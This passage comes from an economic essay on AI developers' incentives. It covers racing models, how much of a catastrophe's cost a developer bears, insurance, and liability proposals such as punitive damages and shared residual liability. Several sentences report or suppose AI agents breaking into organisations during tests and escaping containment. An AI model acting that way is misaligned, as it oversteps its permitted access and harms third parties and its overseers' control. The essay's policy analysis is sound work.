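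In Gan's model, two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to research and run a 53 percent risk. Three labs devote 50 percent and run a 75 percent risk, and four devote the maximum. As the number of labs grows from two to four, each lab's θ falls from a half to a third to a quarter, and each lab has more rivals from whom it could take the prize. If every lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, so that more labs mean more danger at any given pace, research does not always rise with the number of labs. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

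Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Below their critical market size, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, so it has a future worth protecting. Above that size, the firm races despite an expected loss, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt it even if it stayed out. As Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, such a firm may as well take part and hope to win.

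Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, the extra resources may improve safety, according to the University of Chicago's article, because developers can put more into both safety and capability. They probably choose to invest in safety because firms with a valuable future want to survive to enjoy it. Cheaper safety also frees resources, so it may work better when there are few firms, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result concerns resources that firms can use for either safety or capability.

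The models differ on whether one careful firm would influence the rest. According to the University of Chicago's article, if one company could credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' pace, and a large one has a limited effect. If one lab cuts research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls to 57 percent, but this drop is only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

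Publishing capability research could restrain labs more than one lab's example does. If every lab immediately published all its findings, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Each lab's research would then change everyone's danger and everyone's timing in the same proportion, so no lab would have a private reason to hurry. Gan acknowledges that publication would be delayed in practice, that labs would keep some work private and that foreign rivals would also benefit. Any of these could restart the race.

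### Personal and shared setbacks

The models so far start from a shared loss. In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues start with harm that falls only on the developer who skips safety procedures, then let it spread to others in the race. Whether this spread matters depends on how soon someone can win the race.

In an early race, one large prize outweighs everything else. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but suffers a setback with probability p. Two safe developers each expect half of the prize. Two unsafe ones each get half of it s times as quickly, but only with probability 1 − p, so both would do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the race and gets almost nothing. Han and colleagues include those meetings and find that safe behaviour spreads through a population of imitators only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

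If unsafe developers are 50 percent faster (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, developers end up unsafe, although they would be better off if all were safe. In the supplementary analysis, sharing the damage among the racers, equally or unequally, does not change these results. This is probably because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose in a rival's disaster.

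In a late race, the prize is so far away that profits from each round matter more. Sharing the damage then makes developers more willing to take risks, because being careful protects a developer less when a rival's disaster could wipe out its profits. Han and colleagues conclude that holding unsafe developers responsible for bad outcomes would limit unsafe behaviour, at least in late races.

They nonetheless find that sharing the damage raises welfare in late races. When setbacks are fairly unlikely, developers in their model are too cautious, and sharing the damage corrects this by encouraging faster innovation. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. If a disaster also harmed the public, the extra risk-taking could easily reduce welfare, so this result is a poor argument for spreading the losses from a catastrophe.

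### An experiment with private risk

The main experimental evidence on such races concerns harm that falls only on the developer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they were tied.

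Only a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out that participant's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would make safer choices with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found practically no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results. Judging by the regressions and the discussion, unsafe choices seem to have been moderately more common in that version, although a figure caption gives the opposite result.

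Participants responded more clearly to their opponents' choices. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect of race position depended on which other variables the analysis included. These findings also came from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned.

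The rules help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a participant who also always chooses Safe expects 59 points, including half of the prize. Choosing Unsafe in just one round wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 6.7 percent if the maximum risk is 60 percent, or 10 percent if it is 90 percent. The expected scores are then about 103 and 99 points, respectively. Even a developer that bears all the harm (θ = 1) will accept some danger if a small lead decides a large prize.

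The experiment included no shared harm, so it cannot show whether shared losses restrain people less than private ones. It does suggest that increasing the loss from an accident may have little effect while the contest stays the same.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it hurt every company that ran a nuclear plant in the United States. Regulators temporarily shut down similar reactors elsewhere, and public support for nuclear power fell. Later that year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

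INPO's inspection teams included staff from other operators. INPO kept its reports confidential but told the industry's chief executives how each plant had performed, so the head of a badly run company faced embarrassment in front of peers. Federal law also gave the operators a direct financial interest in one another's safety by making them share part of the liability for an accident.

Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it. Plant safety improved during the 1980s,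 but regulation also became stricter, so INPO's own contribution is hard to measure.

The case shows that industry-wide harm can lead companies to accept close inspection by one another. But most of these companies were regional monopolies whose prices the states regulated. A plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to another nuclear operator, so there was almost no prize to compete for. The companies were closer to Gan's labs without a contest, which accept a month of delay if it removes 0.75 percent of the hazard, than to the racing labs, which accept it only if it removes 8.3 percent.

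The operators had depended on one another's safety before 1979, but they founded INPO only after an accident that year, which the industry survived. AI developers might get a similar warning, or their first catastrophe might be too large to learn from. INPO's inspectors could also compare each plant with dozens of similar ones, while AI evaluators have to judge systems that are new and often secret.

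The signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, much as the nuclear operators did through INPO. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A more serious weakness is that the accord is voluntary and its signatories include direct rivals, whereas INPO could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant.

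## How much of a catastrophe's cost would a developer bear today?

Each of Gan's three labs counts a third of the harm, but only because that figure leaves out harm to the public. With the public included, a real developer's private share (θ) of a catastrophe is much smaller. A rough estimate has to account for what the developer's owners could lose, what courts would award and insurers would pay, and what the people in charge personally have at stake.

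These amounts overlap, so adding them up would overstate θ. The market value of a company's shares reflects the profits investors expect, so it already includes the profit from any business the company would lose after a disaster. Damages would also reduce the value of the shares, but shareholders normally aren't liable for the company's debts, so the most they can lose is roughly what their shares were worth before the disaster.

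### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of injurers who cannot pay. An injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it loses everything either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on safety in running it.

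The legal rule affects how much this weakens safety. In Shavell's accident example, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance of a loss of 100 from 15 to 10 percent. Under strict liability, care saves the injurer 5 percent of what it can pay, so it takes care only if its assets are above 60. Under negligence, an injurer that takes proper care owes nothing, so care saves it 15 percent of what it can pay, and assets of 20 are enough. Shavell finds that, in general, the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence.

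That advantage disappears if courts set the standard of care too low. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that does the usual training and testing is unlikely to be liable under current US law if someone bypasses its model's safeguards and uses it for a massive scam. For such harms, θ could be close to zero even if the developer could easily pay the damages.

Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. A small effect works in the other direction, because a company that may go bankrupt pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise receive. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, a dollar of safety effectively costs the company 99 cents.

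### A million deaths

This example estimates the highest θ one leading developer could have. Governments compare the costs and benefits of safety rules using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of about $13 million in recent years. At that value, a catastrophe that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of harm, not counting injuries or property damage.

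Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its fully diluted value, which includes stock options and restricted stock, was $1.8 trillion. Even if a catastrophe that cost $13 trillion made the shares worthless, the owners would lose only 10 percent of that amount, or 14 percent using the larger valuation.

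The maximum θ falls as the harm grows. The table uses the $1.3 trillion figure.

| Deaths | Total harm | Highest possible θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $20 billion | 1 |
| 100,000 | $1.3 trillion | 1 |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 0.10 |
| 10 million | $130 trillion | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | $104,000 trillion | 0.00001 |

The maximum θ depends on the value placed on a life. Halving that value to $6.5 million would double the maximum for a million deaths to 0.20. Courts do not use the official value and may award much more or much less. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its self-driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026).

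θ also varies greatly among developers. A company worth $4 trillion could have a θ of up to 0.31 for a million deaths. The French developer Mistral, which Trout valued at about $6 billion in 2025, could have had a θ of no more than 0.0005.

Victims might receive much less than the owners lost. Most of an AI company's value is in its software, reputation and skilled staff, and much of that could vanish in a bankruptcy before anyone could sell it. Anthropic's share sales brought in about $105 billion in cash, judging by the numbers in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of $13 trillion, and victims might have to compete for it with other creditors. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity and must make many of those payments even if demand falls short, according to Goel's *Inside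 Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*. However, θ depends on the owners' loss, whether or not the money reaches the victims.

### Preventing a disaster and limiting one

A cap on losses affects some kinds of safety work much more than others. Weil points out that once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. His example is a million deaths.

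Suppose a developer worth $1.3 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the law makes it pay for all the harm, up to everything it has. It could buy any of the safety measures in this table.

| Safety measure | Expected harm avoided | Expected loss avoided by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of a million deaths, to 0.5 percent | $65 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Reduce the deaths from 1 million to 500,000 | $65 billion | 0 |
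| Reduce the deaths from 1 million to 100,000 | $117 billion | 0 |
| Reduce the deaths from 100,000 to 50,000 | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

The first two measures are equally valuable to society. The developer would pay up to $6.5 billion for the first, because that measure lowers its chance of losing $1.3 trillion by half a percentage point. It would pay nothing for the second, because it goes bankrupt whether half a million or a million people die. The developer begins to save money only when the death toll falls below 100,000.

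A developer could therefore be willing to buy cheaper testing that catches dangerous systems before release, even though θ is only 0.10. It might not be willing to buy cheaper ways to limit the damage, such as a faster method of shutting down a rogue system across many data centres. Because nobody knows in advance how large a disaster would be, a measure that might keep the harm below $1.3 trillion would still have some value to the developer, but much less than its value to society.

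### Could leading developers pay?

Like Weil, Trout had earlier treated the judgment-proof problem as the main reason AI developers would take too little care. He was surprised to reach a different conclusion in his 2025 paper. He asked whether a developer could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which he considers the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon very probably would, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many startups plausibly would not, although Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise more money.

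Trout's case is stronger now than when he made it. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion then, so a $20 billion liability would have been a third of its value. The same liability would now be about 1.5 percent. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in March 2025 and is now reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers.

But the test sets a low bar. At $13 million per death, $20 billion corresponds to about 1,500 deaths. A million deaths would cost $13 trillion, 650 times as much, and no AI developer could pay that. Whether the leading developers are judgment-proof therefore depends mainly on the size of the disaster, and all of them are judgment-proof for catastrophes on Weil's scale.

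Trout also argues that the basic model leaves out important motives. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. One omitted motive is survival. When a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets, so even a company with few assets may have a strong reason to avoid a disaster. The illustration already accounts for those lost profits because it uses Anthropic's market value. Using only its current assets would give a much lower θ.

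The wish to survive can also make a company less careful. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of an accident or because of poor profits. If accidents are the greater threat, the company may take even more care than is best for society. If poor profits are the greater threat, it takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would cause it to take. Trout thinks falling behind competitors is probably the more pressing danger for many AI startups.

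Anthropic's finances are consistent with that view. Its adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion, according to WGCU, a small sum compared with its computing commitments. The company also warned investors that competitors could gain an edge by developing models faster, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). If extra safety work eliminated a 1 percent chance of catastrophe but raised the chance of commercial ruin by one percentage point, the owners would gain nothing from it, because either event would cost them $1.3 trillion.

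A government rescue would reduce θ further if it protected the owners. Trout thinks a rescue is increasingly likely because US administrations of both parties see the AI industry as critical to the economy and national security. If a rescue left Anthropic's owners with half of their equity, the maximum θ for a million deaths would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. But the government might rescue the company without protecting its owners, and a public backlash could lead to tighter regulation instead of a rescue.

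A plausible estimate for Anthropic therefore has to allow for the possibility that the owners would keep some of their equity. If they expected to lose between a quarter and all of it after a disaster that killed a million people, θ would be between about 0.03 and 0.14. This range is a judgment, since no AI developer has yet caused such a disaster.

### What insurers cover

Developers have some insurance against ordinary accidents. Trout lists policies that cover professional errors, injury and property damage, and, less often, harm caused by cyberattacks. Brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI harms seen by 2025, such as false answers and copyright violations. But few policies mentioned AI, which leaves room for dispute.

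Cover for catastrophes is much weaker. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single error. For example, if a policy pays at most $5 million per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays no more than $5 million in total.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI itself from coverage. Trout cites a November 2025 report that Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. EconoFact reports that some insurers have tried to exclude certain AI incidents. Such exclusions may be hard to enforce because it can be difficult to prove whether a cyberattack involved AI.

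Large developers want more insurance than they can buy. According to EconoFact, the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much as it might need for lawsuits over emerging AI risks. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, although it is unclear how much of the total it would pay directly. The settlement was the largest ever of its kind, but it equals about a thousandth of Anthropic's current value.

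*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) says the market cannot yet provide liability insurance for extreme AI catastrophes. It proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, and estimates that five leading developers, each paying about $10 million a year, could support $350 million to $500 million of initial cover. The higher figure is 0.004 percent of $13 trillion.

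More insurance would not necessarily raise θ. An insurer's payment helps the victims, but the developer bears the cost only through its premiums. If those premiums do not depend on how careful the developer is, insurance gives the developer less reason to prevent accidents it could have paid for itself.

The judgment-proof problem also reduces demand for insurance. Suppose an insurer offered Anthropic full cover for a $13 trillion catastrophe, at a premium equal to the expected payment. Nine tenths of that premium would pay for losses that Anthropic would never bear without insurance, so its owners would have little reason to buy the policy voluntarily. Shavell (2005) analyses compulsory cover as one remedy for this problem in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

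### The wealth and lives of the people in charge

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the initial share price, The Paypers reports. They also control just over half of the votes, according to Goel. They would bear about a tenth of the owners' losses and receive the same share of the gains, so their small stake does not by itself make them more reckless than other shareholders.

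The founders' personal finances could make them more cautious or less. An average founder has about $21 billion in Anthropic shares and might fear losing them more than an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies. But the founders have sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU. At the initial price, that is about $270 million per founder before tax, so a founder could remain very rich even if Anthropic collapsed.

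People who build AI have some reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because they would die too, but their own lives are a tiny share of the total harm. If a developer has 10,000 employees, they would account for one in 800,000 deaths. Even if each employee valued their own life at $1 billion, that would add only about 0.0001 to θ. In a catastrophe that killed a million people at random across the world, about one of the 10,000 employees would die.

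Even a tiny θ can give people a powerful motive for caution, because they compare their own losses with their own gains. In the extinction example, 10,000 lives valued at $1 billion each come to $10 trillion, far more than the company is worth. So a selfish employee who believed the risk was real would have good reason to want the company to be careful.

But their deaths would be an industry-wide harm, so the danger might not stop any developer from trying to deploy first, as in Tan's model. Weil notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all signed a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, yet their companies have continued to compete. They may think the risk is small, or that stopping alone would not protect them.

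Concern for other people could matter more than any of these private stakes, because it grows with the harm. If the people in charge of a developer count each dollar of harm to strangers as a one-cent loss to themselves, θ rises by about 0.01 for a catastrophe of any size. That adds $130 billion to the $1.3 trillion that the owners could lose if a million people die, and about 800 times as much as the owners could lose if humanity goes extinct.

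Some developers clearly have such concerns. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, as WGCU recounts. But their departure does not show how much profit they would give up to protect strangers, and that amount may be the largest uncertainty about θ for the worst catastrophes.

### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face hurt OpenAI even without a court judgment. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in. The company also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was by then worried about the hacking abilities of its next model, so the break-in was probably not the only reason for the delays.

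In Gan's model, a pause costs a lab 0.25 percent of its stake per month without a contest and 2.75 percent in a race. At those rates, a two-week pause would cost a company worth $1.25 trillion between about $1.4 billion and $16 billion. OpenAI probably lost much less, because it stopped only part of its work. But even a tenth of the lower figure, about $140 million, would exceed the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested.

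Hugging Face still bears any costs that OpenAI does not cover. If the pause made later accidents less likely, OpenAI also got some benefit from what it spent, so only part of that cost counts as a loss from the break-in.

There is less evidence of a cost to OpenAI's rivals, and a pause at OpenAI gives them time to catch up. In September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so at most the break-in could have made the investigation more serious.

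Anthropic had similar incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In August it said it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. Less than four months after the July disclosure, investors valued the company at $1.3 trillion. They evidently did not expect the break-ins to hurt its profits for long, although rapid growth could have hidden a modest loss.

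In small incidents like these, a developer may lose more from a pause than the victims lose from the accident. In a catastrophe, the same pause would raise θ very little, because even a $16 billion loss is about 0.1 percent of $13 trillion.

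## Can liability raise the developer's share?

Courts can make a developer pay for harm whose cost would otherwise fall on other people. The effect on the private share (θ), and therefore on the value of cheaper safety, depends first on whether the developer pays only when it was careless or whenever its system does harm.

### A cheaper precaution under two legal rules

Suppose a new AI system has a 0.5 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution would lower that chance to 0.4 percent. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $10 million. Under a negligence rule, American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. By that test, the developer can skip this precaution without being negligent if it costs $50 million, but not if research lowers the cost to $5 million.

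Strict liability needs no such test. The developer pays for whatever harm remains, so it adopts any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In this example, the developer makes the same choices as under negligence, but different people bear the costs.

| Rule | Price of the precaution | Developer takes it | Developer's expected cost | Victims' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $50 million | No | 0 | $50 million |
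| Negligence | $5 million | Yes | $5 million | $40 million |
| Strict liability | $50 million | No | $50 million | 0 |
| Strict liability | $5 million | Yes | $45 million | 0 |

The lower price saves society $5 million under either rule. Under strict liability the developer gets that saving, so it has a reason to fund the research. Under negligence the research leaves the developer $5 million worse off, much as Endres and Friehe found for polluters who only have to meet a standard. A developer that meets the negligence standard bears none of the remaining harm, so its θ is zero. Strict liability raises θ to 1, provided the developer can pay.

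Negligence also works only for precautions that a court can identify. A victim has to show what the developer should have done, and the people who know best usually work for the developer. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview about his proposals, Weil says the main advantage of liability over detailed safety rules is that the companies have to work out how to make a system safe, so the government doesn't need to know. He would like a developer that is unsure of a system to consider waiting six months for better tools. If waiting lowered the risk from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, it would be worth $20 million to a strictly liable developer. Under negligence, a court is unlikely to hold a developer liable just because better tools might have arrived after the release.

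Under current US law, strict liability would apply if a judge decided that training or deploying advanced AI was "abnormally dangerous", a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. Weil favours that classification. But neither rule can make a company pay more than it has, so the judgment-proof problem remains for the largest disasters.

### Charging the large risk to smaller accidents

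Weil proposes making the developer pay before the catastrophe happens. He calls a harm "practically non-compensable" if the victims could not sue or could not collect. Examples are human extinction, a disaster that stops the courts from working, and a disaster that bankrupts the developer and exhausts its insurance. When a system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, Weil would have the court add *punitive damages*, a payment on top of the victim's compensation, to cover the larger risk the developer took.

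In a hypothetical example, a release carries a 0.1 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 billion, and a 5 percent chance of a related smaller accident. The court would charge the developer $200 billion ($10 billion divided by 5 percent) each time the smaller accident happened. The developer would then expect to pay $10 billion, the same as if it could pay for the catastrophe itself.

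A developer worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, would lose all of that in the catastrophe anyway. The court could avoid charging it twice for that loss by counting only the other $8.7 trillion, which would reduce the award to $174 billion. Punitive damages would raise this developer's θ from at most 0.13 to 1.

Punitive damages greatly increase what the developer would pay for safety. Suppose a new method halves the chance of the catastrophe and the chance of the smaller accident. It saves the developer $650 million without punitive damages and $5 billion with them. The $5 billion equals the expected catastrophe harm that the method prevents.

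The award depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. In the interview, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At the $13 million per life used above, the expected loss is $1.3 billion from the first risk and $104 billion from the second. If the jury thought extinction ten times less likely, the total would fall from about $105 billion to $12 billion.

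Weil expects experts for each side to argue over such numbers, and he doesn't think juries need to be precise. A developer responds to what it expects to pay, so random errors cancel out if juries are not biased in one direction. But they don't fully cancel out when some awards exceed the company's value. If the correct award were $200 billion, juries could award nothing nine times out of ten and $2 trillion the tenth time and still be right on average. But a company worth $1.3 trillion can't lose more than that, so it would expect to lose only $130 billion per accident, about a third less than the correct amount.

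### When developers prevent the wrong accidents

The most serious objection is that developers would pay for filters and patches against whatever had led to lawsuits, which would suppress the small accidents but leave the large risk unchanged. Whether this is profitable depends on whether the courts notice. In the table, the developer starts with the same two risks and an award of $200 billion.

| What a safety measure does | Fall in expected catastrophe harm | Developer's saving if the award stays at $200 billion | Developer's saving if courts recalculate the award |
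|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Halves only the catastrophe risk | $5 billion | 0 | $5 billion |
| Halves only the smaller accident's risk | 0 | $5 billion | 0 |

If courts recalculated damages perfectly, suppression would gain the developer nothing, because halving the smaller accident's risk would raise the developer's liability for each remaining accident to $400 billion. Courts that kept using the old figure would reward suppression as much as real safety, and would not reward work aimed only at the catastrophe.

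Weil replies that punitive damages should depend on the kind of accident. He wants courts to consider both the size of the uninsurable risk and how much costly measures to prevent the particular accident would also tend to reduce that risk. The more they would reduce it, the higher the punitive damages should be. Bad legal advice from a chatbot would warrant little, because a developer can fix the advice without making a catastrophe less likely. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers would warrant much more, because the obvious remedies, better containment and a better understanding of why the agent did it, would also tend to make a catastrophe less likely.

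This reply answers only part of the objection. Even after an escape, a developer could choose a cheap remedy, such as blocking only the route the agent used. A jury would have to judge which remedies fix the underlying problem, and AI researchers disagree about that. A developer facing a $200 billion award would also have a strong reason to conceal a small accident. Reporting duties help counter that incentive. A 2025 California law requires certain developers to report specified safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

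The proposal also depends on small accidents being fairly common. If the related accident had a 0.5 percent chance instead of 5 percent, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which is more than Anthropic is worth. If a system behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, a court would never have the chance to charge the developer for the risk beforehand.

Current US law limits the use of punitive damages to raise the developer's share. As Weil explains, courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. If a court had awarded Hugging Face ordinary damages of $100 million, the amount its chief executive asked for, a punitive award of nine times that would be $900 million. The Court has been more flexible where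 a defendant could have done far more harm than it did, which is partly why it upheld punitive damages of 526 times the ordinary damages in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). But a punitive award of $200 billion would be 2,000 times the $100 million, and the recklessness requirement would still exempt developers that took a large risk with ordinary care.

### Making every developer pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that all the other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible developer cannot, each in proportion to its own riskiness. Friedman modelled shared residual liability on the funds that cover insolvent insurers.

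The victims would clearly receive more. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. One developer worth $1.3 trillion could cover 8 percent of such a loss, and five such developers could cover 41 percent, at least in theory.

The effect on a race is harder to predict, because in Tan's model only the difference between the leader's loss and a follower's loss delays deployment. Shared residual liability shrinks that difference. To show by how much, this example uses Tan's winner-takes-all race with the earlier numbers (a 10 percent risk of disaster and an investment of 10). It assumes five developers, each able to pay 400, and a disaster that would do 1,000 of harm to the public. The threshold is the value the technology must reach before a developer deploys it.

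| Rule | Leader pays | Each rival pays | Threshold in a race | Threshold if all five could agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 400 | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Rivals pay what the leader cannot | 400 | 150 | 39 | 122 |
| Rivals pay everything above 200 | 200 | 200 | 11 | 122 |

Shared liability makes the five developers deploy sooner if they race. Under ordinary liability, a developer that stays behind pays nothing for a rival's disaster, which is one reason not to hurry. Under shared liability it has to contribute anyway, so staying behind protects it less. With only two developers, the rival would also pay 400, and the threshold would fall to 11.

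The last column shows the opposite effect. Because the five together now bear the whole 1,000, they would wait until the technology was worth 122 if they could make a binding agreement, as would a planner who counted all the harm. Shared liability therefore makes an agreement more valuable, but it also makes a race without an agreement more dangerous.

Weil's punitive damages do better in this test because only the leader pays them. Ordinary liability leaves 600 of the harm uncompensated, an expected loss of 60. If punitive damages for smaller accidents added 60 to the leader's expected costs, the racing threshold would rise from 56 to 122 without any agreement.

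Friedman's main safeguard against carelessness is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible developer had run out of money. He also considers a lower trigger, where rivals would start paying sooner, because bankrupting a developer on the verge of a major safety breakthrough might be unwise. A lower trigger can be dangerous in a race. With a trigger of 200 (third row of the table), the leader and its rivals lose the same amount, and liability no longer delays deployment. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay, which would restore some of the difference between their losses if that developer survived.

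#### Do risk-weighted contributions help?

Weighting contributions by riskiness restores part of the reason to wait. Suppose one careful developer has half the weight of each of the others. It would then contribute 86 toward the cost of a rival's disaster instead of 150, and would not deploy until the technology was worth 46. If holding back reduced its weight to zero, its threshold would return to 56, the same as under ordinary liability. In this race, weighting can therefore at most restore the restraint that ordinary liability already provided.

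Friedman suggests weighting developers' contributions by a formula based on inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, none of which falls when a developer buys more safety. A developer would owe less if it had fewer customers, but not if it took advantage of cheaper monitoring. The formula would have to include something like audit results before cheaper safety could reduce a developer's contribution.

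Collecting the money in advance would work better. Friedman's example of a risk-based formula is the one the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to charge American banks regularly, not just after a failure. If deploying a riskier system immediately raised a developer's charge by 20, the racing threshold would rise by 22 under any of the three rules, because developers that waited would not pay the increase.

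#### Does mutual monitoring help?

Friedman expects developers that share one another's losses to watch one another. In the five-developer example, a precaution that lowers the leader's risk from 10 to 9 percent saves the leader 4 and each rival 1.5, for a total of 10. If the precaution costs 6, the leader will not buy it alone, but its rivals could profitably pay the 2 by which the price exceeds the leader's saving. At least two of them would have to contribute, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. Once the price fell below 4, the leader would buy the precaution without help.

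Shared liability would also give rivals a financial reason to share safety research, which would make the uncaptured gain smaller. Suppose each of the five could cause its own disaster, and one of them invents a free method that lowers anyone's risk by one percentage point. Under ordinary liability, the inventor saves 4 whether or not it shares the method. Under shared liability, it saves another 1.5 for every rival that adopts the method, or 10 in total if all four do. Friedman argues that safety tools are hard to sell at a profit because others can copy them, so this added reason to share would be useful.

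Whether monitoring would also slow the race depends on what developers can do with the information. It could prompt them to rush to deploy first, as in Tan's model, or help them hold back together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's. Shared liability therefore needs inspections and enforceable agreements.

Agreements between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge but suggests an exemption to remove any doubt. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants AI companies to face more liability, rejected an antitrust exemption outright at a hearing on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A law that imposed shared liability without the exemption could produce the race shown in the table without the agreement to slow down.

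### When the developer passes the bill to its customers

Many people use AI models through another company's product. A model developer may sell access to travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots then give a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) argues that making the developer liable for such accidents may achieve less than it seems to.

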